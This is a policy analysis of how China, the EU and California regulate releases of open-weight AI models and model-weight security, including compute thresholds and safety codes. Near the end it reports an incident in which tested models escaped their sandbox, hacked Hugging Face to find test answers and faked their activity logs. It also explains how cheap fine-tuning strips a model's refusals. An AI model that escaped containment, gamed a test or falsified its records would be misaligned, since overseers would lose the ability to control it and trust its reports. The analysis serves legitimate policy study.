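Other reasons were economic and diplomatic. Universities and research institutes had built about 60 of the 305 Chinese models that the news site 36Kr counted in May 2024, and they could share their work without making a filing designed for consumer products. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes support for open weights as a deliberate response to China's shortage of computing power, one that also gives domestic chipmakers models to optimise for. The government has promoted open-source AI since 2017, and in diplomacy it contrasts Chinese openness with American export controls.

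Meinhardt and colleagues report that Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of downloads on Hugging Face between August 2024 and August 2025, compared with 15.8% for American developers. A filing duty for weights might have slowed that spread. Because Chinese models are downloaded so widely, much of their risk falls on users whom the Interim Measures do not protect.

Critics also doubt that companies took enough care on their own. Just Security cites a Cisco study in which a DeepSeek model failed to block any of the harmful prompts in the test. A service can evidently meet the CAC's demands on political content even if its model is easy to misuse in other ways.

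### Official doubts and scholars' drafts

In September 2025, two bodies under the CAC released the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, with contributions from companies including Alibaba and Huawei. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) calls it the first authoritative Chinese discussion of risks from open weights. The framework warns that a defect in an open base model can spread to everything built on it, and that open models make it easier for criminals to train "malicious models".

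They recommended stronger assessment of how security flaws spread from foundation models and open-source models, a weak remedy because it does not deal with criminals who want the model to be malicious. Their proposal that developers keep sensitive data on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles out of training would be more useful for open releases.

The framework is non-binding guidance, though China tends to turn such documents into standards quickly. Ten days after its release, the standards committee invited organisations to help write a standard for grading AI risk. The framework grades risk by a system's level of intelligence, the nature of its application and the scale of its use. When a developer uploads a model's weights, it knows roughly how capable the model is but not who will use it or for what, so the last two factors are hard to apply.

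Scholars had meanwhile proposed a general AI law. In April 2024, a group of academic institutes published version 2.0 of its Model Law, which added provisions on open source and intellectual property, according to Global Times' *China issues upgraded AI model law, eyeing open source and IP protection* (2024). The additions were meant mainly to help open developers. An updated proposal a year later recommended clearer fair-use rules for training open-source foundation models and a stronger safe harbour to limit providers' liability for infringement, according to MLex's *China's AI law academic proposal highlights fair-use, safe harbor rules* (2025).

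*The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0*, a proposal without legal force, combines open-source governance with a negative list, under which listed activities need a licence and others face lighter requirements. Legislators could in principle have used such a list to require permission before a dangerous model's release. A rival proposal, also without legal force and translated in CSET's *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People’s Republic of China*, set out when developers, providers and users would be liable for misuse.

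Until October 2026, Chinese law therefore did not require developers to complete any filing, test or notice before publishing weights. Meinhardt and colleagues warned in December 2025 that official support for open models was not guaranteed and that a serious incident could lead the government to restrict them quickly. In the summer of 2026, Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* still found Beijing undecided about how to balance openness against security. The first duty that applied to the weights themselves was a trade-law requirement to register exports with the Ministry of Commerce, which took effect on 16 October.

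## What the EU asked of open models with systemic risk from August 2025

The EU's duties have applied to published weights since 2 August 2025, more than a year before China's first such duty took effect. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), published that July, describes which models and developers the Commission thinks the Act covers. The Code of Practice, written by independent experts and published the same month, describes what a provider can do to comply. Neither document binds providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with final authority. But the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, and a provider that doesn't follow the Code has to show in another way that it complies.

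### Which uploads count

The Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate text, speech, or images or video from a text prompt. Developers typically use about that much compute to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data. The test is only indicative. A model that transcribes speech is not general-purpose even at 10²⁴ FLOP, because its task is too narrow, while an unusually versatile model below the threshold could be. Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* notes that the draft guidelines had set the figure at 10²². The Commission raised it because academics and non-profits had trained the smaller models it used as examples only for research.

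When a developer uploads weights for download in the EU, the provider is the developer, not the site that hosts the file. This holds even if the download is free or the developer is in Hangzhou, as long as the upload is part of a commercial activity.

A developer can avoid being a model's provider by clearly excluding distribution and use in the EU. If a European company then builds the model into a product and sells that product, the company becomes the model's provider. The legal duty moves from the developer, which could have tested the model before release, to that company, which received it afterwards. The exclusion does not stop people in the EU from downloading the file.

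For models below the systemic-risk class, the licence decides whether the open-source exemption applies. A developer can lose the exemption by charging for use, limiting the model to research, forbidding redistribution, making users buy support to get access, or collecting their personal data for anything beyond the model's security. The developer can keep the exemption while checking users' identities before a download, if the checks do not discriminate unfairly, for example by country of origin. It can also forbid uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, if the ban is proportionate, though a licence term does little to stop an anonymous user from misusing the model.

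A model with systemic risk has the same duties whatever its licence. The Commission does not accept mitigations as a reason to reclassify a model, and the duties continue while officials consider any other argument. It is harder for the Commission to apply these duties to models trained with just under 10²⁵ FLOP. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal note made a review of the compute threshold a priority for 2026 but postponed work on the criteria for systemic risk.

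### Who answers for a modified copy

Someone who alters a general-purpose model becomes the provider of the new version only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission again uses compute as its indicator, in this case whether the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original model.

Take Llama 3.1-405B, with 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A third of that is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and by the formula C ≈ 6 × P × D, with 405 billion parameters, a modifier would have to train the model on about 5.2 trillion tokens to reach it. Now suppose that someone fine-tunes the model on 10 million tokens of harmful examples so that it stops refusing requests:

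6 × 405 billion × 10 million ≈ 2.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

That is about 500,000 times too little to make this person a provider.

Modifiers who cannot find out or estimate the original model's training compute use a fallback limit of 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP if that model has systemic risk and 3.3 × 10²² FLOP if it does not. For a model like Llama 3.1-405B, the fallback is stricter than the ordinary rule. A modifier who exceeds the limit on a model with systemic risk becomes the provider of a new model with systemic risk and must notify the Commission.

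The Commission justifies the limit by arguing that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification will affect risk. This implies that the original provider can foresee the effects of small modifications, including removing safeguards with little compute, and must address them before release. However, no one is the provider of the copy without safeguards. Officials could argue that removing safeguards significantly changes systemic risk however little compute it takes, since the one-third rule is only indicative, but the Commission tells developers in its *General FAQ* that they become providers only in exceptional cases, specifically above one third. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* describes a further FAQ in which duties may also depend on who has operational control of the resulting system.

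### From the safety framework to the tests

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and only the last concerns systemic risk. The Code has no separate track for open models, so a signatory that plans to publish weights goes through the same steps as one that plans to sell access.

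A signatory first writes a safety framework that defines risk tiers and the safeguards needed at each. The framework also estimates when the signatory will have a model above the highest tier it has reached so far, and records whether governments or other outsiders influence its release decisions. It must be final within four weeks of the signatory's notice to the Commission and at least two weeks before release. The AI Office must then get an unredacted copy within five business days. With a developer's first framework, officials may have only about a week to read it before the weights are public. If the model were closed, they could continue discussions with the developer after launch and still get every copy changed.

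The signatory then identifies the risks. Four are compulsory:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks
- loss of human control over the model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers

The developer must also look for other risks and write scenarios of how each could arise. The drafters' list of possible sources of risk includes the release strategy and how easily an adversary can remove the guardrails. An open developer's scenarios must therefore cover outsiders who remove the guardrails and run the model privately, as well as the product it means to ship.

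In evaluations, testers must draw out the model's abilities at least as well as potential misusers could, by fine-tuning it if necessary, and they need access to the version with the fewest safeguards. The drafters consider 20 business days enough to test for most risks. An attacker using a closed model has to send requests through an interface that the developer watches, but an attacker with an open model can train it on any data for as long as they can afford to, so testers have to do the same. OpenAI's attempt to train gpt-oss to misbehave before publishing it is the kind of test the drafters had in mind. Such a test covers only the techniques known at the time, and the weights will still be available when better techniques appear.

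Independent external evaluators must also test the model, with two exceptions. A signatory that searches early and finds no qualified evaluator may go ahead, but must allow for the added uncertainty. It may also skip external testing if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process. For this second exception, the signatory must show that the new model scores no higher on benchmarks and does not differ in any way that materially raises the risk. If a company publishes the weights of a model it already sells through an API, the scores would be identical, but the exception ought not to apply because the published version loses the API's filters and monitoring.

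Signatories must also monitor a model after release. An open developer can use some of the suggested methods, such as running bug bounties and watching forums, code repositories and known malware, but it cannot log what people do with their own copies. *Beyond the Binary* describes the Code as encouraging developers to focus instead on pre-release safeguards, documentation and warnings to downstream users. The Code still requires whatever monitoring is "appropriate".

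### The decision to release

After testing, the signatory uses the criteria in its own framework to decide whether the risks are acceptable. For each of the four compulsory risks, it must have measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. It must also leave a safety margin in case tests underestimate the model, its abilities improve later, or people bypass or disable its safeguards.

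The signatory may proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable. If it does not, or if it can foresee that they will soon stop being acceptable, it has to act before proceeding. It can withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model, then add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

Most of these remedies assume that the developer still controls the model. For an open release, the only one that works is withholding the weights before they are uploaded. The duty to look ahead is also harder for an open developer to meet. A company that sells access can release a model that is safe today and add filters when attackers improve, but an open developer has to judge before release whether the same file will still be acceptable in a year or two.

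### Safeguards that survive a download

A signatory's safeguards must be robust enough against attacks, and the code gives fine-tuning as an example. They must also suit the way the developer distributes the model. Most of the safeguards the code lists as examples become less effective or stop working when the weights are public.

| Safeguard suggested in the Code | After publication of the weights |
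|---|---|
| Filtering the training data | Lasts, though further training may restore what the model did not learn |
| Filtering and monitoring inputs and outputs | Whoever runs the model can switch it off |
| Training the model to refuse | Lasts until someone fine-tunes it away |
| Staged access, including holding back the weights at first | Ends with the upload |
| Tools that help others reduce risk | Help only those who choose to use them |
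| Mathematical guarantees about behaviour | Apply only to the unaltered model |
| Identifiers and protocols for AI agents | Users can drop them |

Staged access, like Moonshot's with Kimi K3.1 Pro, only gives a developer more time before it uploads the weights. Casper and colleagues report progress on training methods that make open models resist learning harmful behaviour from a few examples, but they consider defences for open models less well studied than those for closed ones. A signatory that relies on such a method would need its own evidence that the method withstands a determined attacker.

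Signatories must also secure the weights against theft until they publish them.

### The report to the AI Office

Finally, the signatory writes a report for the AI Office. In it, the signatory must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, name the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail, and compare the model's risk with safeguards in place to its risk at full capability. For an open release, the risk at full capability deserves most of the attention. The signatory also hands over the test results, at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation, and any reports by outside testers.

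The report is due by the day of release and does not need the AI Office's approval. If the Office considers the signatory to be acting in good faith, the signatory may send a short interim version and deliver the full report up to 15 business days later. The Office might then receive the complete test results three weeks after the weights went online.

A signatory must update the report when something undermines the report's reasoning, and it must report serious incidents. It has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. Each period starts when the signatory learns that its model was involved. A company that runs its own model may learn this from its logs, while the publisher of an open model depends on the police, a journalist or a victim to find out.

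### Whether an open release could pass

An open model can pass if it stays below the risk tiers its developer considers dangerous, even after skilled testers have fine-tuned it for harm. Removing its guardrails then matters little, because the model has little dangerous capability for them to block. OpenAI reports that gpt-oss met this condition in its tests.

An open model whose safety depends on refusals and filters would probably fail under the Code. Suppose a model could give a novice substantial help with a biological weapon, and the developer's framework puts this ability in a tier that requires strong safeguards. A company selling access could plausibly pass with input filters, identity checks and a team that watches for misuse. An open developer has none of these safeguards after uploading the weights, and under the safety margin it must assume that someone will remove the refusals.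 The company could therefore lawfully sell access to the same model that the open developer could not lawfully publish. Although the Code states no separate limit for open models, in effect it limits their dangerous abilities more strictly than those of closed models.

A model trained on filtered data is harder to judge. The developer would have to show that attackers could not easily restore the missing knowledge, and the evidence on whether filtering works is mixed.

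These outcomes depend on the developer's honesty, because it defines the risk tiers and applies them to its own models. The Code also leaves room for an argument from marginal risk. It describes the danger from weapons as "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors", and it suggests that signatories study what other models on the market can do. A European developer could therefore argue that its release lowers no barriers because an equally capable Chinese model is already available. The AI Office can contest that argument, but the Code does not let it veto a release in advance.

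### Open developers and safety advocates

Open-weight companies accept that their releases carry particular risks but reject bans. In July 2026, 32 companies and industry groups, including Meta, Hugging Face and Mozilla, issued a joint statement to American policymakers, according to Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026). They acknowledged "real and distinct risks", including that developers lose control of released weights and struggle to trace altered versions. But they argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that concentrating advanced AI in a few closed models creates single points of failure. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) similarly argues that restricting access may undermine safety.

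The argument that open models help defenders is strongest for software, where a company can use a model to find and fix flaws in its own code. It is weaker for biological weapons, since access to a model does not quickly give a hospital a vaccine. The Code allows for both cases because signatories should weigh the balance between attack and defence, among other factors.

AI Frontiers' guest commentary *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) welcomed the Code as a strong incentive for measurably safer practices. *Beyond the Binary* is more critical of the rules in general, finding no widely adopted standard for when a developer should publish the weights of an advanced model. The Code does not supply one, because each signatory writes its own criteria.

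### Who signed

When the Code opened for signature, Kroet (2025) reported on the news site Euronews that it had 26 early signatories. The list on the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page was shorter in September 2026.

| Position | Developers |
|---|---|
| Signed the whole Code | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM; Mistral AI, Aleph Alpha, Cohere and Black Forest Labs; also WRITER, ServiceNow, Pleias, Open Hippo, LINAGORA, Fastweb, Dweve, Domyn, Bria AI, Almawave and AI Studio Delta |
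| Signed only the safety and security chapter | xAI |
| Refused | Meta |
| Absent | All Chinese developers, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot AI and Z.ai |

The Commission focuses on checking whether signatories follow the Code, and may count their efforts in their favour when it sets a fine. It expects providers that haven't signed to explain how their own measures comply, for instance by comparing them with the Code, and warns that they may get more requests for information and for access to their models.

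Mistral, Amazon and OpenAI have all published weights and signed in full. In November 2026 Mistral also signed the Paris Call for AI Safety, an initiative of the French president whose signatories promise shutdown mechanisms (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). The French safety group CeSIA objected that the call lacks means of enforcement. Mistral can shut down a model on its own servers, but not the copies of Mistral Large 4 that others have downloaded.

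Meta said in 2025 that the Code restricted innovation and that Europe was on the wrong path. It has not signed since, although it now publishes the weights of models from its Muse family. xAI accepted the safety chapter and, TechInformed reported, accused the drafters of "overreach" in the rest. It therefore has to show compliance on copyright and transparency by other means. Both companies joined a White House commitment to independent audits and internal controls in September 2026. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes the commitment as part of a self-regulatory approach.

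Chinese developers also stayed out of a separate EU code on labelling AI-generated content, which about 190 organisations, including Meta, had signed by August 2026. Huxiu's *The EU's "Conditional Need"* (2026), an analysis on a Chinese business site, argues that signing could help them sell in Europe but might conflict with Chinese limits on sending frontier weights abroad, while staying out means higher compliance costs and a loss of influence over the rules. European companies are adopting Chinese models anyway. Siemens, for example, is building Alibaba's Qwen into its product-management software.

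## California's path from a vetoed bill to a disclosure law, 2024 to 2026

California came closer than the EU to forbidding the release of a dangerous model. In August 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have barred developers from releasing a very large model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. A year later he signed SB 53, which requires developers to publish how they manage such risks but lets them decide whether to release a model.

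### What SB 1047 would have required

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, wrote both bills. An early version of SB 1047 covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, models that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as those. The final bill dropped the second group and covered only models that took both more than 10²⁶ FLOP and more than $100 million to train. It would not have covered an equally capable model that cost less than that to train.

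According to the California Legislature's digest, SB 1047 would have required a developer to meet several conditions before training a model, including writing a safety and security protocol and being able to shut the model down promptly and completely. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* would also have required the developer, before release, to test whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The developer would have had to take reasonable care to prevent such harm, and could not have released the model if an unreasonable risk remained.

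Reasonable care is the ordinary standard in negligence law, meaning what a careful developer would do in the same position. Developers would not have needed official approval before a release, but the Attorney General could have sued those that fell short of the standard. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the penalty for a first violation could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power, or $10 million for a model that cost $100 million to train.

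The bill would also have made the original developer responsible for modified copies of its model. According to the blogger thezvi's *Guide to SB 1047*, a fine-tuned copy remained a "derivative" of the original unless the modifier used at least 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the duty of reasonable care extended to derivatives. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that compute, so the original developer would have had to plan for others doing it. Under the EU's rules, by contrast, a copy with its refusals removed has no provider.

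### Why open-weight developers objected, and the veto

According to the Future of Privacy Forum, critics called the shutdown duty technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source development. Legislators largely met this objection by limiting the duty to copies that the developer controls. In August 2024 they also softened the standard from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care" and dropped a planned regulator, the Frontier Model Division. They kept a nine-member board that could adjust the compute thresholds and had a seat for the open-source community.

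The amendments did not settle the harder problem of derivatives. A company selling access to a model could have cited its filters and monitoring as evidence of reasonable care, but a developer that published the weights could not. Open-weight developers would therefore have been responsible for what strangers did with their models, and critics feared that they would stop publishing. Supporters could reply that the bill punished only carelessness about very large harms, and that it was meant for models too dangerous to publish without filters. On either view, SB 1047 would have let developers sell access to a sufficiently dangerous model but not publish its weights.

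The Senate had passed an earlier version of the bill by 32 votes to 1, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), which also quotes current and former employees of AI companies who warned of losing control of autonomous systems. Eight of California's members of Congress, who opposed the bill, wrote to Newsom that such concerns were "hypothetical", according to a September 2026 Mission Local article.

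In his veto message, quoted in KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models and "could give the public a false sense of security". His objection was a good one, because a model's size is a poor guide to its danger. But SB 53 kept the same compute threshold. Legislators conceded in its preamble that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risk and need another law.

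### How SB 53 became a disclosure law

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) set out their principles under the motto "trust but verify". Under this approach, companies design their own precautions and disclose the evidence, because they know most about their models, and public bodies check what they disclose. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment review of SB 53 after its first year, explains that California chose a law that would produce evidence for later laws because acting too early may entrench bad rules and waiting may leave people unprotected.

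That reasoning fits a model on the developer's own servers, because the developer can fix the model if evidence shows it is dangerous. Once a model's weights are published, such evidence comes too late to fix that model and can only improve the rules for later ones.

In July 2025 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the new bill as a "disclosure requirement only", with no duty to keep the ability to shut a model down. The bill then set the revenue threshold for a large developer at $100 million. By September, according to a later analysis by the same committee, legislators had raised the threshold to $500 million and dropped independent audits. They had also excluded risks from publicly available information and limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that result in actual harm. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1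 January 2026.

### A download counts as deployment

*California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with "a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations". The count includes the original training run and later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. A frontier developer is a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model" using that much compute. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

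Most duties that affect open-weight models begin when a developer deploys a model, which means giving outsiders access to it for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". Selling API access counts because customers can use the model and combine it with their own programs. Publishing weights fits the definition even better, since only people who hold the weights can copy the model. The definition does not depend on price or licence, and the law has no open-source exemption.

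The definition excludes giving the model to a third party mainly to develop or evaluate it. A company can therefore send weights to a testing laboratory without publishing a report first. A public download would hardly qualify for this exclusion, since it is open to anyone for any purpose.

Someone who fine-tunes a published frontier model is probably not a frontier developer under the law, because the definition depends on the compute "the person has used" and fine-tuning uses very little. The law also does not make the original developer responsible for the altered copy, as SB 1047 would have done. It requires a new report only when the frontier developer itself deploys a substantially modified version.

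### What developers must disclose

| Duty under SB 53 | Frontier developer with revenue of $500 million or less | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publish, by the time of deployment, a report with the release date, languages, output types, intended uses, restrictions on use and a way to make contact | Yes | Yes |
| Add summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the role of outside testers | No | Yes |
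| Publish and follow a safety framework, and review it every year | No | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of risk from internal use, normally every three months | No | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovery | Yes | Yes |
| Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
| Let safety staff report dangers without retaliation | Yes | Yes |
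| Face civil penalties under the law | No | Yes |

A small company's report does not have to mention danger. A company that gives away its models' weights may earn little from them and so count as small. A start-up could use investors' money to train a model with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, release the weights with a list of supported languages and intended uses, and meet its publication duties without having tested the model.

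A large developer's framework must describe its approach to ten matters, including the thresholds at which a capability could pose catastrophic risk, the mitigations the developer applies, its use of outside assessors and its security for unreleased weights. The framework must also describe how the developer reviews risk assessments when deciding whether to deploy a model. The law lets the developer choose its approach to each matter, including how high to set the thresholds.

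The developer may redact both the report and the framework to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must explain the redactions as far as it can and keep the unredacted text for five years.

### What counts as catastrophic risk

The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things:

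- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

The oversight condition leaves a gap for open models. If a criminal group downloads a model and directs it closely through an attack on a hospital network, a human is supervising, so the attack may not meet the definition, whatever the damage. The attack does meet it if the group gives the model a target and leaves it to run. The condition does not apply to help with weapons, so the definition covers a terrorist who guides the model at every step.

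The definition also excludes risk from information that anyone can already find in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model, such as a published textbook. A developer cannot excuse a release by arguing that another company's open model already gives the same answers, because other foundation models do not count as a source. California's baseline is therefore stricter than the marginal-risk argument available under the EU's Code of Practice, and a series of releases cannot raise it step by step. The exclusion covers only information, and a model that works out why a novice's experiment failed does more than repeat a source.

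### Publishing a model known to be dangerous

No provision in SB 53 forbids a developer to deploy a model because of what it can do. Suppose a company with $2 billion in revenue trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and its testers find that a copy fine-tuned for harmful uses gives novices expert-level help with a pathogen. Under SB 53, that finding would not bar the company from publishing the weights.

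The company must first check its own framework, because the law requires it to comply with it. If the framework promises not to publish a model with such abilities, publishing breaks the law. If the framework says only that senior managers will weigh the risks and benefits, they can do so and then publish the model. The company must also publish a report summarizing the assessment and its result, which it may do at the same time as it uploads the model. The law bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so the company may not claim that the model is safe, but it may honestly report that the model is dangerous.

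A company whose framework prevents it from releasing a model's weights can change the framework. The law gives it 30 days after a material modification to publish the new version and a justification. It could revise the framework on 1 March, publish the weights on 2 March and explain the revision on 31 March. A court might find it misleading to leave the old framework on the company's website in the meantime, so it would be safer to publish the revision first, and the release would still be lawful.

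There are two reasons to doubt that a developer could go that far. The framework must describe how the company applies mitigations, so the Attorney General could argue that a framework with none for open releases does not comply. SB 53 also leaves duties under other laws in place, so victims could still sue for negligence. Either challenge would reach court only after the release.

The false-statement ban is also weaker than it looks for open models. The EU's Code in effect requires developers to test versions of their models fine-tuned for harm, but SB 53 does not. A developer could test only the version it releases, find that it refuses dangerous requests and report that truthfully. It is debatable whether omitting fine-tuned versions would be misleading, and the law excuses statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances.

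SB 53 mainly requires companies to keep their own promises, so it becomes weaker when they weaken those promises. In the summer of 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that rates AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned commitments to pause development near certain red lines, KQED reports. Companies can also be more cautious than the law requires. SB 53 left the decision on releasing Claude Mythos Preview to Anthropic, under its own framework, and in April 2026 Anthropic kept the model from general release after it found and exploited unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave selected organisations access so that they could repair their software, according to the California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026).

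Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation depending on severity. Under SB 1047, the developer of a $100 million model could have faced a penalty of up to $10 million for a first violation. A $1 million penalty would be a minor expense for a company that can afford to train such a model.

### Which published models pass the threshold

SB 53 applies model by model. OpenAI can be a large frontier developer because of its closed models and still owe no report for smaller open ones. Its own figure for training gpt-oss-120b was 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, each of which can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. Even at full speed throughout, that comes to

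2.1 million × 3,600 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 7.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP,

or about 8% of California's threshold. OpenAI also published the model five months before the law took effect. When it trained versions of gpt-oss to misbehave before the release, it did so voluntarily. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B reached 38% of the threshold.

It is harder to tell whether the law covers the newer American releases. Meta and Amazon easily pass the revenue test, so the answer for Muse Glimmer, the published version of Muse Spark, and Ergo depends on training compute, which outsiders cannot work out from the weights alone. A model with 100 billion active parameters would need about 170 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶ FLOP in initial training, five times as many as DeepSeek used for V4-Pro. Compute used for reinforcement learning also counts and can add a good deal to the total.

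A developer can also train a very large model, keep it private and publish a smaller one trained on its outputs. The statutory count covers compute used for the published model and any earlier model it modifies, but the statute does not mention compute used to train a separate teacher model. In October 2025 the Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported estimates that only a few models of any kind exceeded the threshold. More do now, but much of the open-weight field is still below it, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro when only its initial training is counted.

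The law requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after, whether to update the definitions. The department must consider the views of the open-source community and whether outsiders can verify that a model is covered. It can only make recommendations, so changing the threshold requires a new act of the legislature.

### Compliance and the Hugging Face hack

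Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had made voluntary promises to do safety testing before the law existed, and Senator Wiener's office presented SB 53 as turning those promises into legal duties. Publishing safety frameworks was therefore not new to the largest companies, but it is harder to establish whether they follow them. Mission Local reports that Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, told a hearing on 10 August 2026 that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying".

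The hearing followed the law's first serious test, which involved unreleased models rather than published weights. In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, with their safety filters switched off. The models escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face to look for the test answers. About 700 agents carried out some 17,600 actions in four days, and the research group METR found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs.

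The state's Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports, concluded that the hack did not meet the threshold for a critical safety incident. Most categories of such incidents require death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. Another covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, but only outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior" and only if the deception shows materially increased catastrophic risk. The office's conclusion is debatable because OpenAI designed the test to elicit hacking, not the faking of logs.

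An attack with a downloaded model would be even less likely to produce a report. The category for unauthorised access to weights does not apply once anyone is allowed to download them. The 15-day reporting period begins only when the developer discovers the incident, so open models raise the same difficulty here as under the EU's reporting deadlines.

Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the hack. Representatives Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna did not regret opposing that bill, and Khanna preferred federal regulation. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Wiener doubted that a state could still do much about models that people anywhere can already download, many of them from overseas.

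Other states have followed California's approach. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, requires incidents to be reported within 72 hours, a shorter deadline than California's. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the New York, California and Illinois laws as built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. It argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

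Attorney General Rob Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September and sued it on 16 November 2026. His office alleges that the company knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public (California Department of Justice, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). *'Autonomous' Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI* (2026) describes a claim under the Unfair Competition Law, an older statute against unfair, unlawful or fraudulent business practices. The state also calls OpenAI a public nuisance (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit*, 2026). It seeks civil penalties and an order that OpenAI change its practices.

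These older laws have no compute threshold, so Bonta could try the same claims against a company that published the weights of a dangerous model of any size. He would have to show that the company had acted unfairly or misled people, which is harder if it had disclosed the danger as SB 53 requires. Even if he won, a court order could affect only how the company handles future releases.

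## Duties to guard weights before release, 2025 to 2026

The EU has imposed a duty to guard model weights since August 2025 and California since January 2026, while China relies on general data and cybersecurity law. Such a duty makes sense even for a developer that plans to release its weights. If someone steals or leaks them early, the developer can no longer choose the release date, and the model may become public before the developer has finished testing it or trained it to refuse dangerous requests.

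### The LLaMA leak

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, and let researchers apply for the weights. About a week later someone posted the files on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but the files kept spreading, and within weeks hobbyists were running the smaller models on laptops.

The leak most likely came from someone whose application Meta had approved, so stronger defences around Meta's servers would probably not have helped. Meta had planned to release the weights to a limited group, but a single recipient could make them public.

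Meta trained the largest LLaMA model on 1.4 trillion tokens, so its initial training took about

6 × 65 billion × 1.4 trillion ≈ 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP.

The training compute for Meta's leaked model was about 5% of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and 0.5% of California's threshold. If the same leak happened today, neither set of rules would normally have required Meta to guard the weights.

### When the EU duty begins

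Under *Article 55*, a provider of a model with systemic risk must ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. In *Recital 115* (European Commission), the legislators explained that providers should consider accidental leaks, unauthorised releases and theft, and should protect the model "if appropriate, along the entire model lifecycle". The Commission could not enforce the duty until 2 August 2026, a year after it took effect, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

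It is less clear when the duty to secure a model begins. *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, notes that the Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Read literally, this exclusion means that a model still in training is not yet a general-purpose model, and its developer has no duty to secure it. For an open-weight model, the duty would then begin on the day the weights were released.

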